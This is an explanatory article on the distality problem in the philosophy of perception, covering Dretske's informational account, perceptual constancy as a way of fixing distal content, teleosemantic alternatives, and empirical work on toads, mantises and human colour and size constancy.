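# Perceptual constancy and multiple proximal routes as a solution to the distal content problem

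## Why is it a problem that a perception is about the object and not the signal?

When a person sees a snake, the perception is about the snake, not the light it reflects or the pattern that light makes on the retina, even though both also help to cause the perception. In the philosophy of mind, explaining why is called the distality problem. A distal cause, such as the snake, lies far back in the causal chain that leads to a mental state, while a proximal cause, such as the retinal pattern, lies close to that state. Anyone who hopes to explain what mental states are about by looking at their causes faces this problem, and philosophers have argued over it since the early 1980s. Much of the argument concerns the American philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that many different signals lead to the same inner state, and that the object is what they have in common.

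### The causal chain and the idea of content

Suppose a walker sees a snake on a path in daylight. The snake's skin reflects sunlight, some of which enters the walker's eye. The lens focuses this light onto the retina, where it forms a pattern with roughly the snake's outline. Receptor cells turn the pattern into electrical activity, which the optic nerve carries to the brain. After several more stages, the visual system enters a state, R, and the walker steps back. The snake caused R, but so did the light, the retinal pattern and the activity in the optic nerve.

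A state's content is what it represents, and it determines what must be the case for the state to be correct. If R has the content that there is a snake ahead, then R is correct when there is a snake ahead and incorrect when the walker is looking at a coil of rope. An incorrect state is a misrepresentation, and many philosophers hold that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

The choice between distal and proximal content therefore affects which states count as mistakes. In poor light, a coil of rope can throw much the same pattern on the retina as a snake would. If R were about the retinal pattern, the walker would have made no mistake, because the pattern is there. Distal content also explains people's behavior better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), someone sees a chair as a solid thing at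 a distance. A person whose visual state represented only a stream of light would have no reason to walk over and sit on the chair.

This is a problem for philosophers who want a naturalistic account of content, one that explains how a state can be about something using only the kinds of facts that the natural sciences already recognise. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known statement of the motive, quoted in Cohen's *Information and Content*. Fodor expected the physicists' final catalogue of basic properties to include charge and spin but not aboutness, and concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." That something else cannot already involve meaning, or the account would be circular. Convention explains why the sign "%" means percent, but it cannot explain what the activity of nerve cells is about, because nobody made an agreement about that activity.

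Causation looks like a good candidate for what makes a perception about its object. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as much, so resemblance cannot make it a photograph of Judy. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this line of thought to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, which helped start the modern debate.

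The simplest theory of this kind, which Fodor named the crude causal theory, equates the content of a type of state with whatever reliably causes states of that type. Nobody accepts it, but Garson uses it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* because it makes the difficulty easy to see. Snakes and snake-shaped patterns on the retina both reliably cause the state R.

### How information passes along the chain

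Dretske tried to do better by replacing bare causation with information. The mathematical theory of communication, from which he started, measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver on average. It does not specify what information any single signal carries, and a theory of content needs exactly that. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, gave this definition:

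A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability that there is fuel, given the reading, is 1. That probability must also rest on a lawful dependence rather than luck. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even when both rooms are at 72°F, because the reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder.

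Dretske required a probability of 1, which sounds impossibly strict because the spring in a gauge can always break. He replied that anyone who calculates such probabilities treats certain background conditions as fixed. He called these channel conditions, and an intact spring is one of them. He rejected any lower threshold partly because he wanted information to be the kind of thing that yields knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. A threshold of .9 would also allow a signal to carry the information that something is F (at .91) and the information that it is G (at .91) without carrying the information that it is both.

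The reason that matters for the distality problem is what Dretske called the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy preserves everything in the original. If carrying information requires a probability of 1, the principle follows, because C never occurs without B, and B never occurs without A, so C never occurs without A. If it requires only a probability of .9, the principle can fail. With a probability of .91 at each step, the probability of A given C may drop below .9.

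To apply the principle to the snake, we can assume for now that only one retinal pattern leads to R and that the channel conditions exclude ropes and other lookalikes.

1. R occurs only when the optic nerve is active in a certain way. So R carries the information that the nerve is active in that way.
2. The nerve is active in that way only when a snake-shaped pattern is on the retina. By the xerox principle, R carries the information that the pattern is there.
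3. The pattern is there only when light with a certain structure enters the eye. So R carries the information that such light is entering the eye.
4. Such light enters the eye only when there is a snake ahead. So R carries the information that there is a snake ahead.

Given R, each of these conditions has a probability of 1. Dretske's definition does not allow degrees of carrying information, so it does not favour the snake over the retinal pattern. If content were just the information carried, R would have all four contents at once.

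The chain also continues beyond the object. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes the passage from Dretske's 1981 book in which he asks why we hear the bell rather than the button or the membrane vibrating in the ear. A solution therefore has to exclude the links on both sides of the object.

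A rule in Dretske's book, followed strictly, makes a signal's content the link nearest to the inner state. As Cohen sets it out, the rule says that a signal's content is the information it carries that is not nested in anything else it carries. One piece of information is nested in another when the second carries the first. The pressing of the button is nested in the ringing of the bell, so the rule excludes the button. But the ringing is nested in the vibration of the eardrum in the same way, and the snake is nested in the retinal pattern, so the rule excludes the bell and the snake too. Dretske saw this difficulty and appealed to the variety of signals to address it.

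Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected to the xerox principle on the ground that information decays as it passes along a chain, and that a theory should allow for this. That seems right as a description of nervous systems, but a less demanding notion of information makes the distality problem worse. If each link preserves the condition before it with a probability of .91, and errors do not cancel out, the probability falls to about .83 over two links and to less than .4 over ten. A graded measure ranks the links, but it generally puts the nearest one first. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer informational theories, which focus especially on cognitive science, still attribute content at the wrong distance.

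### Two problems that are easy to confuse with it

Causal theories also face the disjunction problem, which often appears alongside the distality problem. If ropes sometimes cause R, the crude causal theory implies that R has the content "snake or rope" and not "snake", so the walker who jumps back from a rope has made no error. The disjunction problem concerns different objects that each start their own causal chain, whereas the distality problem concerns different links in a single chain.

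An answer to the disjunction problem can leave the distality problem unsolved. Suppose that only causes operating under normal conditions count towards content, where "normal" means good light, a short distance and an unobstructed view. This excludes ropes, because the walker would not mistake one for a snake under those conditions. It does not exclude retinal patterns, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories points out, they lead to the inner state in the best viewing conditions as well as the worst.

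Philosophers also ask which property of the object a state represents. In the standard example, a worm crawls past a toad, a group of cells in the toad's midbrain called the T5(2) cells becomes active, and the toad tries to catch the worm. Philosophers who agree that this activity represents the object crawling past still disagree about whether it represents that object as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated moving along its longer axis. Garson notes that the literature sometimes calls this question the vertical problem and the distality problem the horizontal one.

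Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains how experiments can help with the vertical problem. A piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement activates the toad's T5(2) cells, though it is neither a worm nor food, while food without that shape and movement does not. So the cells respond to shape and movement. But this experiment compares properties of one object and assumes that the toad represents that object. A similar comparison between the object and the pattern on the retina would give the unwelcome answer that the toad represents the pattern, because a worm-shaped pattern would activate the cells even with nothing in front of the toad, and a worm that produced no such pattern would not.

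### Why biological function does not settle the matter

Information is also inadequate as a basis for content because it cannot be false. If R carries the information that there is a snake ahead, then there is a snake ahead. Dretske dealt with this by appealing to the functions of signals. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where they have put it in the wrong place. In the brain, he thought, signals get their functions through learning. When a child who has learned what birds are calls an aeroplane a bird, the child is in a type of state that developed to respond to birds.

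Teleosemantics is the family of theories that make content depend on functions of this kind. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske developed it in the 1980s. Most of its supporters understand functions historically. On their view, a trait has the function of doing something if earlier instances did it and this helps explain why selection favoured the trait. The selection is usually natural selection, though many accounts also allow learning. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Since a trait can have a function it fails to perform, misrepresentation can be understood as a failure of function.

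Karen Neander applied the idea to perception through response functions. A system has a response function when its function is to produce a certain state in response to a certain kind of cause, and on her view the state represents that kind of cause. The toad's visual system has the function of producing T5(2) activity in response to worms (or to small, elongated, moving things; the difference does not matter here). So T5(2) activity represents worms even when something else sets it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Their visual systems are producing the prey state in response to the wrong things.

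This handles error well, but the distality problem returns. Earlier toads that responded to worms ate better than toads that did not, and they responded to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. Both responses help to explain why natural selection favoured the toads' visual system, so both meet the definition of a function. So does the response to the light entering the eye. Neander herself grants, in a passage that Balthazar quotes, that when selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for both. T5(2) activity then has the contents "worm" and "worm-shaped retinal pattern", along with several others.

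The obvious objection is that toads get their food from worms, not from retinal patterns. This idea is central to Millikan's theory. She takes a state's content to be the condition that explains how the mechanisms that use the state did their job in the past. For example, the mechanism that shoots out a frog's tongue has the job of feeding the frog. It did that job when there was food in front of the frog, so the theory places the content outside the animal from the start.

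On this account, the frog's visual state means "frog food", although its visual system cannot detect whether anything is nutritious. Neander and Peter Schulte object that this fits badly with the science of vision, in which the visual system represents surface features such as shape and movement before anything deeper. Philosophers who accept this objection have to explain distal content in terms of the causes that perception responds to. In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) calls the distality of perception a fundamental problem for such theories, and both he and Neander add conditions to response functions to solve it.

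## How is the convergence of many signals supposed to pick out the object?

Dretske answered the distality problem in the section "The Objects of Perception" of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He used what he called primary representation to exclude causes beyond the object, such as the pressing of a doorbell's button, and perceptual constancy to exclude the signals between the object and the perceiver. A perceptual state shows constancy when the proximal signal changes but the state and the object's property stay the same.

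### Primary representation

The experience of hearing a doorbell carries information about both the bell and the button. Dretske's point is that it carries information about the button only because the button is connected to the bell. Suppose a short circuit makes the bell ring from time to time with nobody at the door. The experience still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries the information that someone is pressing the button. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* paraphrases the definition that Dretske drew from such cases roughly as follows:

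A state S gives primary representation to B and secondary representation to P if and only if S's ability to carry information about P depends on the informational link between B and P, but its ability to carry information about B does not depend on that link.

By this definition the bell has primary representation and the button has secondary representation. If the button is so rusty that it squeaks loudly when pressed, a person indoors can hear the button itself, whether or not it is wired to the bell, so the button then has primary representation too, as it should.

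The same test gives the wrong answer, though, for causes between the bell and the perceiver. The experience carries information about the bell only because the ringing is linked to the vibration of the eardrum. If earphones produced that vibration with no bell nearby, the experience would still carry information about the eardrum but none about a bell. So the experience seems to represent the eardrum primarily and the bell only secondarily. Dretske raised this difficulty and conceded that his distinction did not remove it.

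### What constancy adds

He replied that the experience does not carry the information about the eardrum that the objection assumes. As a person walks towards a door, its image on the retina grows, but the door does not seem to get bigger. Perceived colour and shape are similarly stable when the lighting or the angle of view changes. If different retinal patterns lead to the same experience, the experience does not carry the information that any particular one of them is present. A state cannot give primary representation to something it carries no information about, which rules out the eardrum and the retina and leaves the object. Kim Sterelny also appealed to constancy in *The Representational Theory of Mind* (1990).

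The argument has five premises:

1. An object with a certain property, F, reaches the perceiver through different proximal signals on different occasions.
2. All of these signals lead to the same type of state, R.
3. R occurs only when there is an object that is F.
4. R represents a condition only if R carries the information that the condition holds.
5. Among the conditions that R carries information about, R represents the one to which it gives primary representation.

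Premises 1 and 2 imply that no single signal has a probability of 1 given R, so by premise 4 R represents none of them. Premise 3 implies that R carries the information that the object is F, and premise 5 excludes anything beyond the object. The conclusion that R represents the object also needs an assumption that Dretske left implicit: nothing else between the object and R has a probability of 1 given R. Critics have attacked this assumption by proposing that R carries information about the whole set of signals.

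### An example with numbers

Suppose a disc 10 centimetres wide is in front of a viewer on half of all occasions, and that it is equally often one, two and three metres away. At those distances it takes up about 5.7, 2.9 and 1.9 degrees of the visual field, which gives three retinal patterns, p1, p2 and p3. The viewer enters state R whenever the disc is there and never otherwise. Given R, each pattern has a probability of 1/3. The probability of the disc given R is the sum over the three routes:

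P(disc | R) = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) = 1

So R carries the information that the disc is there, but not the information that p1 is on the retina, or p2, or p3. This blocks the chain of steps that gave R several contents in the snake example, even though each pattern still carries information about the disc.

The mathematical theory of communication gives the same result in bits. Adams explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that narrowing n equally likely possibilities to one generates log₂ n bits of information. Someone who knows only that R has occurred needs another log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, to know which pattern is on the retina, but needs no further information to know that the disc is there.

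Small changes to the example show how much depends on the details.

| Situation | P(disc given R) | P(p1 given R) | What R carries information about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disc is equally often at each distance | 1 | 1/3 | The disc |
| The disc is at one metre on 98% of the occasions when it is present | 1 | .98 | The disc |
| The disc is always at one metre | 1 | 1 | The disc and p1 |
| The disc is equally often at each distance, but a lookalike causes 1% of the occurrences of R | .99 | 1/3 | Neither |

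The third row shows why the signals must actually vary. A visual system that could cope with other distances, but never had to, would be in the same position as one with a single route. The fourth row shows that Dretske's strict definition can also rule out the object, since a single lookalike in a hundred is enough to do so.

The example also simplifies how vision works. A 20-centimetre disc at two metres produces the same size image as the 10-centimetre disc at one metre, so image size alone does not determine the object's size. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, an excerpt from the same chapter, accepts that the light reaching the eyes is very often ambiguous in this way, but answers that visual experience also draws on other signals, including head position and the angle and movement of the eyes. Each route to R therefore combines signals, such as a 5.7-degree image and signs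 that the object is one metre away.

### Which state stays the same?

The argument requires a state that stays the same when the signals change. Dretske explained how a system could have one with the example of a speedometer that registers speeds from 0 to 99 miles per hour and feeds a device that plays one of four tones to indicate which gear a novice driver should use. One tone sounds at every speed from 25 to 49, so it carries the information that the speed is in that range but not what the exact speed is. Dretske held that all recognition involves discarding detail in this way. A program that matches letters against a stored template recognises an A in only one size and typeface, whereas a reader recognises it in many.

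However, the tone is still about the car's speed, only less precisely than the pointer is. Discarding detail has replaced one speed with a range of speeds without making the content more distal. An opponent of Dretske can say the same about R and the three retinal patterns.

It is also doubtful that visual experience is the state that stays constant. The essay *Perceptual Constancy* points out that people can easily tell the sight of a telephone pole at 100 metres from the sight of the same pole at one metre, and a penny seen head-on from one seen at an angle. They respond differently even if they judge the size and shape to be the same. Dretske should agree, because he compares experience to a photograph, which shows that a cup contains coffee only by also showing roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

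This richness causes a problem for his argument. Suppose an experience carries the information that a pole is 8 metres tall and 100 metres away. Such a pole takes up about 4.6 degrees of the visual field, so the experience also carries information about the size of the retinal image, which constancy was supposed to prevent. Because people judge distance only roughly, the experience may only narrow the image down to a range of sizes, but that is still information about the retina. R must then be narrower than the whole experience, perhaps the part concerned with size alone, or a belief about size.

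Dretske's argument works better for beliefs, and he gave a version for them later in the book. Someone who believes that Elmer died may have read it in the newspaper, heard it from a friend or seen it happen, and the belief is the same in each case. Dretske contrasted this with a voltmeter, in which a difference in voltage can move the pointer only by way of a current, a magnetic field and a turning force on the armature. The pointer's position therefore carries information about all of them, and according to Dretske this is why voltmeters have no beliefs. Having several routes can hardly be enough for belief, though, since an engineer could add a second mechanism that moved the same pointer.

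### The premise behind the later disputes

In his 1983 précis of the book, Dretske stated the claim about varying signals in its strongest form while explaining how information can cause a belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern causes the belief that she has arrived, then the information that she has arrived causes it. There is little reason to mention information in this simple case, because the pattern of knocks is an obvious physical cause. But in perception, he argued, an indefinitely large number of sensory inputs lead to the same cognitive outcome, and they have "no identifiable physical (nonrelational) property in common". They do share the information they carry, so only a description in terms of that information captures the causal regularity.

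Most of the later disputes are about this premise, which combines two claims. The first is that perceivers respond to the varied inputs in one way, which researchers can test by measuring constancy. The second is that the inputs have no physical property in common. Critics who deny this argue that the inputs do share a property, though often a relational one such as a ratio, and that R could represent that property.

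Dretske's own example suggests that the word "nonrelational" does not protect him from these critics. He counts the timing of the knocks as a nonrelational property, although a rhythm consists of relations between one knock and the next. He seems to mean to exclude relations between a signal and its source. If so, a ratio between two parts of a retinal pattern is as physical and nonrelational as the rhythm of the knocks, and finding one that all the signals share would show that the premise is false.

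### The 1983 exchange and the demand for certainty

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the précis with a response from Dretske and commentaries, several of which bear on the probabilities that the argument uses. Suppes's *Probability and information* gives the example of a Geiger counter. Every real counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, so the probability of a particle given a click is below 1. By Dretske's definition, the click then carries no information that a particle was there, which Suppes thought absurd.

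Dropping the demand for certainty weakens the argument from constancy. In the example of the disc, R raises the probability of the disc from 1/2 to 1 and the probability of each pattern from 1/6 to 1/3. Both probabilities double, so a theory that measured information by how many times more probable R makes a condition would rank the disc and each pattern equally. A threshold of .9 would give Dretske the result he wants when the disc is equally often at each distance, but not when it is at one metre 98% of the time. Only a threshold of 1 excludes every individual pattern however unevenly the signals are distributed.

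Dretske's appeal to channel conditions, such as an intact spring, does not cover indeterminism, which the philosopher David Armstrong named in the title of his commentary, "Indeterminism, proximal stimuli, and perception". If the laws that connect objects, signals and nerve cells are probabilistic, R might occur without the object even when every part of the system works perfectly, so there would be no faulty part to assume away.

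According to Cohen, Barry Loewer's commentary on information and belief raised problems about how to interpret Dretske's probabilities, and Loewer returned to them in 1987. The figure of 1/3 in the example shows why the interpretation matters. If probabilities are frequencies, the figure depends on which occasions one counts, and someone who has only ever seen the disc from one metre away has a state that carries information about p1. Dretske would prefer to appeal to laws and to what would have happened in other circumstances. The disc could have been further away, and R would then have occurred with a different pattern. But a lookalike could also have been in its place, and R might have occurred then too.

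So the argument has to count other distances as real possibilities while ruling out lookalikes. In the précis, Dretske proposes holding fixed the stable and enduring conditions, and he admits that choosing them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This explains why a change of distance counts as a real possibility and a broken spring does not. It gives a weaker reason for excluding a coil of rope on a woodland path, since ropes are no more a fixed feature of the woods than distances are.

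Dretske could exclude the rope by considering only the period in which a person learns a concept. He wrote that teachers take care during this period that the signals are good enough to carry the information, and that later mistakes do not affect the content. Cohen objects that most signals have no clear boundary between learning and later use, and that innate states have no learning period at all. The restriction also means that the signals must vary in the right way during learning. Cohen reports a case from a later paper by Loewer in which a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Throughout learning, the child's uses of the word carry information about pictures of aardvarks and not about the animals, yet the child has learned a word for the animals. Even very varied pictures would not help, because every signal would still come from a picture.

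## Do animals have states that stay constant while the signals vary?

Dretske's argument requires a type of state that stays the same while the signals leading to it change. Some researchers test for such states within one sense, usually sight, by changing an object's distance or lighting. Others look for nerve cells that respond to the same thing through different senses. An animal can have constancy within one sense without having such cells, or the reverse, and the two support the argument in different ways.

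### Size constancy in toads and mantises

To study how toads hunt, experimenters move small cardboard shapes around a toad and count how often it turns towards them. In *Correlation Analysis of Prey Feature Detectors in Toads*, Ewert and colleagues (1978) cite several experiments in which hunting toads responded to a shape's absolute size rather than the size of its image. A toad that responded to image size would treat a shape 2.5 millimetres wide at 70 millimetres the same as one 5 millimetres wide at 140 millimetres, because both take up about 2 degrees of the visual field.

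The German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues also looked for this constancy in single nerve cells. They recorded from freely moving toads while a square circled them, and varied the square's size and distance. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that retinal cells responded to the angle the square took up in the visual field. Cells in the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that contains the T5(2) cells, responded to the square's actual size, within limits, which is close to what Dretske's premise requires.

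The result depended on the toads being free to move. In toads paralysed by a drug, the tectal cells responded to visual angle, as the retinal cells did. Toads can judge distance even with one eye, partly from how the lens focuses and partly from motion parallax, in which near objects shift more than distant ones when the viewer moves. Paralysis probably disrupts these cues. Each route to the tectal state therefore combines a retinal image with other signals, as Dretske said of human vision. He could count free movement among his channel conditions.

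Midwife toads judge prey mainly by visual angle about two weeks after metamorphosis, but about six months later they can judge its absolute size. If constancy determined what a state is about, the state that guides a young toad's hunting would be about something close to the retinal image, while the same state in an older toad would be about the prey. This would be odd, since both toads use the state to catch food.

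Praying mantises hunt without size constancy. In *Small or far away?*, mantises viewed simulated prey at different apparent distances. At 2.5 centimetres, they struck most often at prey that took up 11.25 degrees of the visual field. At 3.75 and 5.63 centimetres, they preferred 25.31 degrees. Those angles correspond to widths of about 0.5, 1.7 and 2.5 centimetres, whereas a mantis with size constancy would prefer the same width at every distance. *A computational model of stereoscopic prey capture in praying mantises* reproduces this behaviour well with a single model neuron tuned to visual angle and to disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images.

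So an animal can catch prey with a state that does not track the prey's size. Dretske's argument gives no reason to think this state represents size rather than a combination of angle and disparity. But the mantises did prefer a consistent distance, so the argument might still apply to a state that tracks distance.

### How constant is human perception?

A white shirt reflects yellowish light under a lamp and bluish light under a clear sky, yet it looks white in both. Researchers score this constancy with an index on which 0 means no constancy, 1 means perfect constancy, and anything above 1 means the observer overcorrects for the colour of the light. Suppose a new lamp shifts the light from a grey card by 10 units towards yellow, and an observer adjusts a patch until it looks grey under that lamp. The index is roughly the observer's adjustment divided by the shift in the light, so an adjustment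 of 10 units gives 1 and an adjustment of 5 units gives 0.5.

Color constancy scores vary widely with conditions. *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which four observers averaged roughly 0.5 in two of three conditions under yellowish light, and slightly less under bluish light. Scores are higher in realistic scenes. *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research* (2021) reports 85% to 94% constancy in virtual reality, and cites earlier experiments with real scenes that found up to 80% and above 90%. Lightness, which runs from black to white, shows a similar pattern. *The Reality of a Head-Mounted Display (HMD) Environment Tested via Lightness Perception* (2024) reports 75% to 85% for a virtual-reality headset, compared with averages of 65% for flat screens and 80% for real objects.

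*Color constancy in real-world settings* (2024) attributes the difference to the cues available. Its observers came close to perfect constancy when they did a natural task in a natural environment. Observers can also overcorrect, which gives a constancy index above 1. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* (2025) reports an average index of 1.16 in shadows cast by sunlight in a scene also lit by skylight, and 1.08 under skylight alone. It concludes that constancy works as well in shadows, but with only three observers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

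Size constancy also depends on what experimenters ask. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, describes a 1977 review by V. R. Carlson that separated three kinds of instruction. When experimenters asked about the shape or size an object projects to the eye, people's answers were close to the projection. When they asked how the object looked, the answers showed either perfect constancy or underconstancy (a compromise between the object and its projection). When they asked about the object's real size, people were accurate or overestimated it.

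The psychologist Carl Granrud attributed such results to reasoning. On his account, distant objects look smaller to adults and children alike, and children learn to allow for distance between the ages of about 5 and 10. Children who could not yet reason about the effects of distance gave the same answers whether he asked how big an object looked or how big it really was. If Granrud is right, the state that stays constant at long distances is a judgement rather than a visual experience, which fits the earlier suggestion that Dretske's argument works better for beliefs. Studies of infants cannot settle the question for long distances because, as the meta-analysis *Development of size constancy in children* (2026) points out, they use objects less than about two metres away.

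### What imperfect constancy does to the argument

A state with imperfect constancy still tracks the signal in part. To see how much, we can measure colour on a single scale. Let c be the colour of the surface and l the shift that the lighting adds, so that the light at the eye is e = c + l. If k is the constancy index, the perceptual state r is:

r = c + (1 − k)l = kc + (1 − k)e

When k is 1, r depends only on the surface, and when k is 0, it depends only on the light at the eye. In between, it is a mixture of the two. Suppose the lighting can add anything from 0 to 10 units.

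| Constancy index | Range of surface colours compatible with r | Range of light at the eye compatible with r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single value | 10 units wide |
| 0.9 | 1 unit wide | 9 units wide |
| 0.5 | 5 units wide | 5 units wide |
| 0 | 10 units wide | a single value |

At a score of 0.9, which is typical in a realistic scene, r narrows down the surface much more than it narrows down the light. At 0.5, it is equally informative about both. In both cases, several surface colours are compatible with r, so r does not carry the information that the surface has one exact colour.

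Dretske could answer that r represents a range of surface colours. At an index of 0.9, the surface falls within its 1-unit range with a probability of 1, but so does the light at the eye within its 9-unit range. So r can still have a proximal content, though a less precise one, as it could with the size of the retinal image. A rule for choosing the more precise content would select the surface whenever the index was above 0.5, but Dretske has no such rule.

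Grouping states into broad categories, such as "grey", hides small shifts but does not remove them. Near the boundary between two categories, a change of lamp can still change which category the same surface appears to belong to. In 2015, some internet users saw a photographed dress as blue and black while others saw it as white and gold, which shows how much perceivers can differ when a scene gives few clues about the lighting.

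### When several senses reach the same cell

Signals from different senses can converge on a cell without producing constancy. Ewert describes many cells in the toad's brain that respond to both sight and touch. Some respond to movement anywhere in the visual field of one eye and to a touch anywhere on that side of the body. Their activity cannot specifically indicate a worm, because almost any nearby movement or contact would produce it. Another type responds to a large stationary obstacle for a few seconds and then stops. A touch on the skin makes it respond to the sight of the obstacle again, so touch alters the effect of vision rather than providing a separate route to the same response.

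Mammals have cells that combine sight and sound in the superior colliculus, the counterpart of the toad's tectum. Alex Meredith and Barry Stein described such cells in cats in *Interactions among converging sensory inputs in the superior colliculus* (1983). Many responded to either a light or a sound, and some responded much more strongly to both together than to either alone. One event can reach such a cell by two routes, but the cell's activity differs with the route. The constant state would have to be something coarser, such as the cell firing at all.

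Human "concept cells" show the most striking convergence of different signals. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from 993 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells, in eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes to locate the source of the patients' seizures. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In 2009 Quian Quiroga and other colleagues added names spoken by a computer voice, and found cells that responded to a person's picture, written name and spoken name.

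A photograph of Berry and the sound of her name share no obvious physical property, so these cells fit Dretske's description of varied inputs better than size or colour constancy does. But a patient can hear the name when Berry is thousands of miles away, so the cell's activity does not carry the information that she is present. It looks more like part of a thought about her than a perception of her. The name also activates the cell only because the patient has learned whom it refers to. A theory that used this route to explain content would have to explain that learning without assuming that the patient could already think about Berry.

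### Burge's line between perception and registration

Dretske used constancy to decide which of several things a state represents. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge uses it to decide whether a sensory state represents anything at all. He holds that a sensory system is a perceptual system if and only if it has constancies. Other sensory systems only register information. Their states correlate with conditions in the body or the surroundings, and may have the function of doing so, but they are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

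Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from water with too much oxygen. Dretske suggested that a bacterium misrepresents its surroundings when someone holds a bar magnet nearby and draws it the wrong way. According to *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023), one of Burge's reasons for rejecting this view is that the organism's sensitivity to magnetic fields and the biological use of that sensitivity already explain its behaviour, so describing its state as inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation.

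Burge also argues that biological success does not always coincide with accuracy. An animal that flees from a harmless shadow may have an inaccurate perception, but a system that causes many false alarms may protect the animal better than a slower, more accurate one. So he does not think failure to perform a biological function can be what makes a perception inaccurate.

He thinks constancy does call for an explanation in terms of accuracy. Altschul (2015) illustrates this with edges in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*. A sudden change in brightness across the retina can come from a change in the surface, such as spilled ink on a page, or from a change in the lighting, such as a shadow. The retinal pattern alone does not determine which. The visual system treats a blurred edge as a sign of a shadow, because shadows usually have blurred edges. A spotlight with a very sharp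 edge therefore makes part of a pavement look like a different colour or material. Burge calls such regularities formation principles, and they explain both why vision usually represents the surface accurately and why it sometimes errs.

Springle doubts that the science requires this notion of accuracy. She cites Neander's observation that researchers who study frogs and toads rarely discuss what a T5(2) cell represents, and instead discuss appropriate responses. Springle thinks constancy may be just a reliable way of responding to things as conditions change. Burge could point out that colour scientists measure constancy by comparing what people see with the actual surface. But scientists can score people against the surface without assuming that vision has the function of matching it.

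### Does constancy explain how a state can be wrong?

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher argue that constancy does not explain error. They start from the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between responding to something and recognising it. A response simply happens, and we could describe it as a response to any of several links in the causal chain. Recognition can be mistaken, so there must be a fact about what the animal was supposed to recognise.

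Adams and Maher compare a constancy mechanism with shivering, which they say has the function of indicating that a mammal's body temperature has fallen too low. A mammal can malfunction by shivering when its temperature has not fallen, but Burge would not call that inaccurate. A constancy mechanism differs because it indicates something outside the body despite changes in the signal, but Adams and Maher see no reason why that should turn a malfunction into an inaccuracy. Burge answers that constancy separates reality from appearance, but a retinal image is as real as the table that causes it.

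They add that a sphere has the same outline from every direction, yet nobody concludes from this that people perceive cubes but not spheres. This example is less persuasive because the size of the sphere's image still changes with distance, and the visual system that handles a cube's changing outline also processes the sphere's.

Adams and Maher's other objection is that a state is accurate or inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can change its behaviour in response to its inaccuracies. When someone says that a window should be shut, the standard comes from outside the window, and the window cannot respond to failing it, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can. Constancy mechanisms often produce underconstancy and cannot correct it, so by themselves they do not meet this condition. A group of animals might, since there is some evidence, which Adams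 and Maher treat cautiously, that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones.

The condition is hard to apply to simpler animals. Ewert reports that a toad shown the same worm-like dummy repeatedly will eventually stop trying to catch it, but that a dummy with different markings can bring back the full response. The toad changes its behaviour after a series of mistakes, but Ewert classes this as a kind of learning that needs no reward or punishment, so the repetition may explain the change rather than the mistakes.

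The best reply to Adams and Maher is that a state can be wrong even if nothing in the system can detect or correct the error. On Altschul's account of Burge, which he developed to answer the disjunction problem, a perceptual state's content depends partly on what caused states of that type while the visual system was evolving. Sharp edges usually marked a change of surface in that environment, so the state they produce represents a change of surface. Under the spotlight there is no such change, so the state is inaccurate whether or not the viewer finds out. The monkeys seem to support this reply, since an adult can correct a false alarm only if the alarm was already false.

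Adams and Maher could answer that the standard and the ability to enforce it arise together, as they may in a game. But it is hard to believe what would then follow, that a vervet that grew up alone, with the same eyes and brain as any other, might have no accurate or inaccurate perceptions, however well it avoided eagles.

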